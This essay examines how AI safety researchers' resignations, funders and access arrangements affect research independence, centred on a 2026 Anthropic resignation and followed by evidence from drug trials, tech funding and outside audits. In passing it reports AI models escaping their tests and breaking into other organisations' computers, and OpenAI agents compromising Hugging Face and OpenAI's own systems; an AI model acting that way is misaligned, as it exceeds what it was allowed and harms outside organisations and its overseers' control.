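In *One exit after another*, Tech Brew doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" before disappearing would stop anybody. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. In the same week, the news site Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader became "chief futurist". The team was supposed to keep the company true to its purpose of benefiting humanity.

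### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was almost unknown and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His job had been to make models more capable, though ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher.

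Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only four months earlier because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his *Wall Street Journal* interview, says he still concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

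In his posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his explanation of why people build something they fear. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while staff at Anthropic had, but were trying to build it first because they did not trust anyone else to be responsible. He regarded that as an arrogant gamble for a private company to take.

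In the longer text that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, Coxon said that recent incidents had made an agreement on pace between American companies more feasible. He thought a global race would be harder to prevent and might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Rejecting the older chemist's argument to George, he asked researchers at the companies whether they would keep their heads down because the work was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

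He revealed no misconduct. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected that a company under pressure to race would cut corners. He said he was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed no company secrets and had only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. Anthropic also lost little labour when he left, since a company that large can replace someone who has been there for four months.

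The remaining thing he could gain by leaving was credibility. Anthropic's shares vest after six months, so he gave his up by leaving two months early, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which is a reason for slight caution about that argument. But he had criticised OpenAI too, and his warning was unlikely to raise either company's share price if regulators believed it.

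### The colleagues who stayed

Two senior people at Anthropic then confirmed parts of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct about what staff believe. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee models, said he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way of aligning them.

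This resembles what Hirschman found in the GDR, where some people's departure roused others who wanted to stay. Coxon could say what his former colleagues believed, but a sceptical listener might have dismissed him as someone who had lasted four months. Hubinger and Marks were harder to dismiss because they held senior jobs and still had reasons to protect the company's reputation. They could also describe the state of its research with an authority Coxon lacked, since he had worked in a different part of the company.

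Coxon had said that both companies were behaving irresponsibly and had called on researchers to demand different conditions. Hubinger and Marks agreed with him about the danger, but neither confirmed everything he said or joined his call. Specialists already knew about the danger. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it.

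### A very large audience

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By late September they had reached more than 170 million. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Their proposals ranged from a mandatory "kill switch" to a pause in advanced AI, and some wanted a dedicated committee.

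Congress did little at first. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) found no sign that Republican leaders in either chamber considered the matter urgent. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

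Coxon had help reaching this audience. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. A network of researchers at non-profits quickly spread his statements. Later in September, Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had been working with him on media appearances. The report relied on two unnamed people and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. He answered "Not at all" when a Fox News host asked him that day whether he had worked with any third parties.

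He told the *Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before posting it, and that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile commentary, treats his answer on Fox as false. If the firm was already acting for him, his Fox answer was wrong, but his statement to the *Post* could still be true.

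The dispute has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and Hubinger and Marks did not need a press agent to form their beliefs. It matters for a researcher who hopes to repeat what Coxon did. She would need a network ready to spread her message, as well as the courage to resign. She should also disclose any help she receives, because even a small evasion can greatly weaken a warning that depends on the speaker's honesty.

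### How much can Coxon take credit for?

Within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of rival companies agreed that AI development should slow down, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. By late 2026, the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. New York City's council was considering a package of AI bills, and its speaker asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

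These events came after Coxon's resignation, but so did the effects of other events that summer. In June Anthropic had called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* records, and the US government had restricted one of Anthropic's models days after its release. In July OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. That month people protested against data centres in many parts of the country, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow development. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training or testing before he left.

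The first days of September were also full of AI news. OpenAI had just released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and told journalists that it amounted to artificial general intelligence. Altman warned G20 officials that things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted quickly. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed the press about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. The *Hindustan Times* profile says that Coxon "lit a match" to a pile of worrying developments. That description is fair, but it also implies that someone else might have done the same a few weeks later.

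One way to judge what Coxon deserves credit for is to look for people who mentioned him when they acted. Senator Bernie Sanders cited him in a letter inviting colleagues to a private briefing, and the speaker in New York asked for him by name. Coxon probably deserves credit for that briefing, his own testimony, and much of the public's sudden interest. His credit for the dialogue with China and the White House accord is much more doubtful, since governments and companies had many other reasons to act after the summer's incidents.

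Claims that a resignation led to a bill need particular care. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting three senators behind a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and stop dangerous models. The article appeared four days after his first post and offers no evidence beyond the timing. It also claims that Congress had ignored earlier warnings from Hinton, Leike and Sutskever, although Sutskever praised OpenAI when he left. The article suggests, more plausibly, that Hubinger's support made the difference, but the summer's break-ins are just as good an explanation.

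The timing of Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which leaked in October, could mislead readers into thinking it was a response to Coxon. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* explains that the government could ask a court to block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic said that it had been promoting the underlying proposals since June. Its head of federal affairs, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said that the draft did not yet include Amodei's newer ideas about pacing because the company was still working out whether they could become policy.

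Suppose, purely for illustration, that given the summer's events there was already a 70% chance that the heads of the main companies would call for a slower pace before the end of the year. If Coxon's resignation made that certain, he raised the chance by 30 percentage points. In the 70% of cases where they would have made the call anyway, he only brought it forward, perhaps by two months. Both effects can be valuable, but he would deserve credit for much less than everything that followed.

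Coxon and Sharma both left Anthropic in 2026 with a frightening public letter. Sharma was more senior and worked on safety, but his letter had far less effect. By September, models had broken out of their tests and a network was ready to spread the news. Coxon also made a more specific accusation, and his colleagues supported him within hours. Seniority clearly wasn't decisive, but nobody can say which of the other differences was, because they were all present at once.

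Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Anthropic's share sale in November suggests that the resignation did not greatly worry investors. President Trump rejected regulation and called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax. Public attention had grown greatly, but the companies were still building more powerful models.

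### Exits that leave no trace

All these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose 40 people leave safety jobs in a year, four of them publicly, and only one, who left publicly, changes something important. A newspaper reader would conclude that leaving works a quarter of the time, but the rate among everyone who left is one in 40. Weisband and Franck found that 91% of the American officials they counted left without a public protest, and historians rarely ask what those departures achieved.

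Contracts have made the record of departures even less reliable. Someone who left OpenAI silently before May 2024 may have been content, or may have signed an agreement to stay silent that she wasn't allowed to mention. Those departures therefore don't show that the company had few critics.

Reasons for leaving can also be disputed. In the week Sharma and Hitzig resigned, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI posted friendly farewells, but Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew also relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had recently opposed a planned mode for adult conversations in ChatGPT and questioned its safeguards against child exploitation. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether to count her departure as a principled exit.

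Departures that created competitors with famous products are easier to notice than others. This could make leaving look more harmful than it is, just as the famous warnings make it look more beneficial than it is. A fairer study would follow everyone who left a safety team in a particular year, including those who moved to a rival, joined a government institute or stopped working on AI.

Some quiet exits would count as successes in such a study. Shapiro's example is Thomas Jefferson, who resigned as Secretary of State in 1793 without openly criticising President Washington. By Weisband and Franck's definition, he made no protest. But he had already encouraged James Madison to answer the government's case in print. After two quiet years at home, he returned to lead the country's first opposition party, which eventually defeated the policies he had resigned over.

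## Does the employer or funder decide how independent research is?

When Timnit Gebru left Google and founded an institute with money from charitable foundations, she changed who paid for her research. Many people expect such a change to make research more independent. Researchers can check this in medicine, because companies and public bodies often test the same drugs and most published trials name their funder.

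Studies of technology research mostly count ties, meaning jobs, grants or joint projects through which a company could influence researchers. Few measure the effect of the company's money on the research.

### What drug companies' money does to results

The standard summary for medicine is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017 for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It reports most differences as risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in one group by how often it happens in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

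| Industry studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded trials favoured the drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry-funded trials did. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) describes favourable efficacy results as "about 30 times" more likely with industry funding, which must be a mistake for 30 per cent. Lundh's team rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The four papers on harms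 are too few to show a difference in either direction.

The industry's trials did at least as well as the others on standard checks of method. Patients and doctors in them were less likely to know who was receiving which treatment. A reader who looked only for sloppy methods would therefore have missed the bias.

The pattern has exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports the opposite result in animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol. Even there, the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of the 19 studies with industry money, compared with 21 of the 28 without it, though that gap may be due to chance.

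None of these comparisons proves that money changed the results, since a company may pay for trials of drugs that work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

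Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's support. The difference shrank a great deal when Oostrom added unpublished trials, so most of it comes from which trials get published.

If a company runs ten fair trials of a drug that is no better than its rival, five might favour the drug by chance. If the company publishes those five and only two of the others, doctors see five wins in seven trials, or 71%, even though every scientist involved may have been honest.

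In 2005, leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide disappointing ones. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after that date, though other rules and attitudes were also changing, so registration may not be the only cause. An AI company that publishes its reassuring safety tests and holds back the alarming ones would mislead people just as hiding disappointing trials does, even if its researchers ran every test well.

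University scientists do not necessarily control their trials either. At a National Academies workshop, Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, described a study of 200 industry-funded trials. The sponsor took part in designing 92% of them, analyzing the data from 73% and reporting 87%. Of 80 academic investigators who answered questions, only a third said that an academic had the final say.

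### How sponsors choose the questions

A sponsor can also affect research before anyone collects data. Bero and her colleagues reviewed 36 studies of sponsors' influence on research agendas and found that industry tended to favour questions about things it could sell. Research funded by the gambling industry tends to look for the causes of addiction in gamblers' genes or psychology. Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Among projects sponsored by the food industry more widely, 40% dealt with lack of physical activity and 10% with highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

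Five tobacco companies paid for a research centre on indoor air. Most of its projects went through peer review and covered questions such as whether carpets give off harmful gases or whether an office plant improves the air. None of these dealt with second-hand smoke. The centre studied that in separate projects without peer review, and the results were used in court.

Bias in which questions researchers ask is harder to detect than bias in their results. When a result looks suspicious, another team can ask the same question and compare answers, as Oostrom did with Effexor and Prozac, but there are no answers to compare if no team has asked the question. Exercise does affect health, so the studies Coca-Cola funded could all be correct and still give readers the wrong idea of what causes obesity.

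There is also no agreed number of studies that should be done on sugar. Independently funded research is an imperfect comparison, because scientists choose topics partly by reading published work, including work that industry paid for. Study registration cannot help either, because a sponsor has nothing to register for a study it never starts.

Researchers may not notice the influence. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that most earlier work relied on surveys, interviews or case studies, and that survey respondents can overlook outside pressures on their choices. Scholars have disagreed about how far industry has skewed university research. The clearest evidence comes from internal company documents, such as those that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release, but few other industries have had to release as many.

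AI companies could bias the choice of research questions in the same way. If a company paid only for research on how criminals misuse its models, the public would learn little about how those models behave when nobody is misusing them, even if the company published every result.

### Ties between researchers and technology companies

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some time received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. They could not classify the other 118, so the share for all 267 is between 29% and 73%.

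Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had received company funding. The same tables show company funding for 48 of the 83 professors who worked on any kind of AI, also 58%. Those who wrote about ethics were no more likely to receive it, so the figures are not evidence that companies were courting their critics.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this funding lets companies influence what professors study, even if nobody intends it. That is plausible, but they did not compare the work of funded and unfunded professors. They measured only whether professors had funding ties, defined so loosely that a single award many years earlier counted.

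A newer study looked at published papers. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their employees. They counted only ties recent enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure:

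- 49% of the papers had at least one author with such a tie.
- 20% of the papers revealed a tie anywhere in the text.
- Of the 227 papers whose authors declared that they had no competing interests, 42% had one.

Of the journals' academic editors, 34% had ties, compared with 21% of authors. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, the researchers concluded that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. That figure is less certain because they extrapolated the reviewer estimate from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

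This study includes even slight ties. A professor who wrote one paper with a Microsoft employee two years ago counts as tied when she publishes research about Twitter. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors had connections of their own to declare. Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at conferences that two of them attended, and their research centre had received money from Microsoft.

The study's findings on research topics come closer to showing an effect of company ties. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. A company might prefer the first topic because it directs attention to users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether company money had changed researchers' interests or had gone to people who already had those interests.

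That matters a great deal when judging a particular researcher, who may have done nothing to please her sponsor, but it matters less to the public because in either case people learn more about users than about platforms.

### Control of data and computers

The essay *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains why technology companies can shape research more easily than most sponsors. A competitor or a health service can buy a company's drug and test it. Only Meta can run an experiment across all of Facebook, and its scientists generally need approval to publish what they find.

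A company can also try several versions of a study in private and publish the most flattering one. Twitter, now X, tested whether notes written by users would slow the spread of false posts. The researchers measured sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing was already over, so readers could easily overestimate how well the notes worked. When Meta's researchers measured Facebook's benefits to well-being, they accepted weaker statistical evidence than the joint studies of the 2020 US election required for its possible harms.

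These examples show how bias could arise but not how often it does, and the authors chose them to make a case. The correction used in the election studies is also good practice when researchers test many outcomes at once.

Meredith Whittaker worked at Google for over a decade and helped to organise a staff walkout there in 2018. In her essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argued that the advances in AI since 2012 depended mainly on data and computing power that a few companies controlled. University researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced systems therefore needed those companies' help, whoever paid their salaries. She compared the companies' influence to that of the US military over American science during the Cold War.

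Whittaker identified a form of dependence on companies that a search of grants and CVs would miss. A professor who takes no company money may still be unable to repeat her experiments if a company withdraws access to its model. Whittaker did not measure how this dependence changed anyone's findings.

### Google's review of sensitive papers

In December 2020, a few weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for research on "sensitive topics". Scientists had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as facial analysis or classifying people by race. In at least three cases that year, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

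The report became known for a manager's instruction to "strike a positive tone". Abdalla and Abdalla describe this as an instruction Google gave its scientists in general. But Reuters attributed it to one senior manager reviewing one paper, who added that the authors should not hide from the real challenges.

The episode shows that Google intervened in the wording of particular papers. Nobody outside Google knows how many others it changed, or how many its scientists never wrote because they expected trouble. The many papers Google published on responsible AI would be a weak defence, because their number doesn't show what the review stopped.

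### The dispute over "ethics washing"

Google had published principles for AI two years before the Reuters report, and many other organisations had done the same. Ben Green, in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which two dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. He argues that such efforts were often vague and had no means of enforcement, and that they let companies engage in ethics washing, or using the language of ethics to deflect criticism and regulation without behaving any better.

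Critics make a similar complaint about the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded with the stated aim of developing good practice. One member said that the charities and universities involved had no power and mainly gave the partnership legitimacy. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left because it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes.

In the same special issue, Elettra Bietti replied that critics can go too far, which she called "ethics bashing". She agreed that companies abuse moral language, but thought critics were wrong to treat moral philosophy as worthless or as a rival to law and political organising. Critics who accuse a company of wrongdoing need some account of why its conduct is wrong, and moral philosophy can supply one. Green also distinguishes ethics as a form of inquiry from what companies do in its name.

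Their positions are compatible, since a company can employ serious philosophers and ignore them. The number of principles a company publishes does not show whether it ignores its philosophers. A list of products that its ethics staff had delayed or stopped would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish one.

### Outside bodies and their funders

Google itself has argued that funding can discredit research. When a non-profit called the Campaign for Accountability criticised Google's links with academics, the company replied that the campaign received money from Oracle, a competitor. The reply raised a fair question about bodies that call themselves independent, though it did not show that the criticism was false.

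Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, ran into this problem with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it released in November 2024 to test AI models. The following month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, could solve about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and funded the problems, and could see most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

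Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said the contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and probably used less computing power. The funding most clearly affected what Epoch could tell people about its own work.

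The Stanford Internet Observatory depended on a university. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, founded it in 2019 to study the abuse of social media, and its staff tracked false rumours about the 2020 election. Republicans in Congress accused it of helping the government censor conservatives and demanded its records, and activists sued. The legal costs reportedly ran into millions of dollars.

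Stamos left as director in late 2023. In June 2024 Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down and had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory because of outside pressure, saying that the founding grants were running out and that work on child safety would continue. Whichever account is right, the election research ended even though no social media company had the power to end it.

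Researchers who study existential risks, which threaten human extinction or something comparably permanent, depend heavily on a few wealthy donors. Cremer and Kemp (2021) report in *Democratising Risk* that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a total of $196 million to work on risks from AI. Zoe Cremer worked at that institute, and Luke Kemp worked at a Cambridge centre that the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had co-founded.

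In their paper, Cremer and Kemp criticised the field's dominant approach, which they thought relied on an unusual set of moral views. Under one influential definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but made no major technological progress. They doubted that most people would agree, and noted that the approach seemed to appeal to the field's main funders. A donor who accepts that definition will probably pay for different research from one who rejects it. Again, this link doesn't show that funding changed researchers' views, since the donors may have chosen researchers who already agreed with them.

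Cremer said in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish, and over whether funders would then refuse to support them and their institutes. Senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticized the field's central figures might lose their grants. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified.

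They reported no threats from donors, and they published the paper. Their account is therefore weak evidence of how donors behave, but better evidence of what researchers feared. Fear can suppress criticism even if the donor would have welcomed it, and nobody can count the papers that more cautious people decided not to write.

Donors can also have ties to the companies their grantees examine. When Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024, he said he wanted to move away from the power dynamics of philanthropy. He also thought the foundation would benefit if his role in its grants were less ambiguous, especially since he is married to Anthropic's president.

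### Four questions about a research job

An employer's name reveals little about these arrangements. It is more useful to ask who sets the research question, who can block publication, who controls the data, and who can end the job. Nobody has tested how well the answers together predict independence, but each question corresponds to a way someone influenced research in the cases above.

| | Sets the question | Can block publication | Controls the data | Can end the job |
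|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google researcher in 2020 | The researcher, with extra review of sensitive topics | Google | Google | Google |
| Epoch AI, on FrontierMath | OpenAI commissioned it and Epoch designed it | OpenAI could delay news of its own role | OpenAI owned the problems | Epoch, which had other funders |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Its researchers | No company | Social media companies, for much of it | Stanford, or donors who stopped giving |
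| Cremer and Kemp | Cremer and Kemp | No donor | They needed no private data | Institutes that relied on a few donors |

The evidence is strongest on publication, because Oostrom traced most of the sponsorship effect to trials that were never published. A right to publish is also the easiest of the four protections to write into a contract. The clause should cover unwelcome results and the identity of the funder, and limit how long a sponsor may delay publication. Bero told the National Academies workshop that sponsors sometimes propose changes to the contract later, so a researcher also needs to know whether her university or institute will support her if she refuses.

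A right to publish does not help a researcher study a question she has no money to pursue. She could seek a grant that lets her choose the topic, or ask the sponsor to let an outside panel choose among proposals. Control of the data is harder to negotiate, since a company can withdraw a model from everyone at once. Her independence then depends partly on whether she can do useful work without the model, as Cremer and Kemp could.

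The answer to the fourth question depends on how many funders there are as well as who they are. Suppose an institute employs ten people and one donor provides 70% of its budget. If that donor leaves, seven people may lose their jobs, and the staff know this when they decide whether to criticise the donor's favourite idea. If five donors provide 20% each, losing one would threaten two jobs. But if all five are friends who made their money in the same company, a paper that offends one of them may offend the rest.

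## Can a researcher have access and independence at once?

Cremer and Kemp didn't need private data to criticise their field. But a researcher who wants to know how an unreleased AI model behaves has to ask the company that built it, and the company can attach conditions. Universities and companies have tried several ways of giving outsiders access without employing them. The outsiders' independence depends mostly on who grants the access, who can revoke it, who pays, and who approves what they publish.

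### Social scientists in the laboratory

Synthetic biologists redesign living cells, for example to make yeast produce a drug. In 2006 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a group of laboratories that Jay Keasling led from Berkeley. The NSF gave the centre about $23.3 million and required it to study the ethics, security and social effects of its own work, according to GMWatch's *Lab fight raises US security issues*, a reposted press report.

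The anthropologist Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett took on the task of designing a new way for scholars of human affairs to work with biologists, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*. The Human Genome Project had paid scholars to study the consequences of genetics. Rabinow's group wanted to work alongside the biologists during the research, and called its programme "Human Practices".

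The collaboration broke down, and Rabinow resigned amid complaints that the centre was not doing enough to prevent a biological disaster. The two sides may never have agreed on what his job was. The press report calls him a biosafety expert whom the centre hired to evaluate security and ethics and report to its top administrators. But OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice*, which sets out the programme's aims, assigns security, environmental and health risks to Kenneth Oye of MIT, and ethics and ontology (the philosophical study of what kinds of things exist) to Rabinow. This mismatch could easily have disappointed both Rabinow and any biologists who expected a safety checklist from him.

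He also had no power over the experiments. The NSF's condition required the centre to have someone in his position, but not to follow his advice. He did keep his freedom to publish, and Rabinow and Bennett (2012) gave their own account of the experiment in *Designing Human Practices*.

Other projects were trying similar collaborations at the time, as Balmer and Bulpin point out in a review of that book. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University ran one of them, Socio-Technical Integration Research, also with NSF money. He placed doctoral students in laboratories for about twelve weeks each. The students regularly asked a scientist about a decision she was making that week: what the opportunity was, what she was taking into account, what else she could do, and what might follow from each choice.

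Fisher and his colleagues reported that scientists changed some of their materials, experimental designs and safety practices after these conversations. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the people who asked the questions also reported the changes, and the scientists might have made them anyway. Still, Fisher's students seem to have had an easier time than Rabinow. They asked about small decisions that the scientist could change herself, and they did not report on her to her superiors. Asking good questions is not enough to get a company to postpone a launch by three months.

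### Meta and the 2020 election

Meta let 17 academics study how its platforms Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Gary King and Nate Persily, who had founded an organisation to promote such partnerships, recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker as the academic leads, who then formed the team. The academics settled before they began that they would publish whatever they found without interference from Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. They also took no pay from the company, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

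The project also had an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed it throughout and could comment publicly. He published his assessment in *Science* in 2023 as "Independence by Permission". He called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, but concluded that the project was "not a model for future industry academy collaborations".

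Wagner found that Meta mostly kept its promises, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* reports, but he complained about the agenda. Meta's researchers expected experiments that changed people's feeds to show no big effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first. In *Does social media polarize voters?*, also from the university, Wagner says one could read this as an attempt to ensure the first headlines were about how little harm the platforms did.

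One of those experiments removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which did not reduce polarisation and left people knowing less about politics. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, then wrote that research was finding little evidence that key platform features alone cause harmful polarisation. The academics who ran the studies disputed his interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*.

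Meta's expectation may have been correct. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, reports an experiment in which removing political advertisements from users' feeds for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on their knowledge, polarisation or turnout. So the order of publication may not have misled anyone about the effects of these changes. But the experiments tested changes lasting weeks or months, and cannot establish how fifteen years of Facebook affected American politics.

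The contract protected each paper, probably well. But the academics, unlike Meta's staff, had never worked with Meta's data, and the contract could not help them know which questions the data might answer. Their permission to study one election also gave them no right to study the next.

### Axon's ethics board

Some companies ask outsiders for advice through an ethics board, whose members keep their jobs elsewhere. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that such a board could reduce risks from AI by advising the directors, overseeing releases, commissioning outside reviews or receiving reports from whistleblowers. It also warns that other teams may check less carefully themselves if they rely on the board. A part-time board may not be able to do the checking for them.

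Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, had a board that advised it on AI for about three years. In June 2022 the company announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. A majority of the board had recently advised against even a limited trial of such drones with the police, and Axon had not consulted the board about using them in schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned.

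Axon paused the project within days. Nine respected people had left together and explained why, and their departure had stripped the company of its ethical credentials. According to Hirschman's later account of exit, leaving under those conditions should have some effect. The company also faced a wave of public criticism, so the members were only partly responsible for the pause.

They could only do this once. Later in 2022 Axon set up the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products. If the nine had wanted a lasting say over drones, they would have needed a board whose decisions bind the company. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram. But a company gives up much less by accepting a ruling on one post than by letting outsiders stop a product.

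Google's experience was worse. It closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, because people objected to some of the members.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, did some of the first outside evaluations of AI models, testing early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it told people not to regard either model as "audited", because the work was informal and provided no meaningful oversight.

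It got much further inside in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI asked for an outside analysis. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the terms:

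- OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The agents had misbehaved in similar ways since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but all of that was out of scope.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The investigators could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were any good.
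- OpenAI handed over about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 of their messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine researchers.
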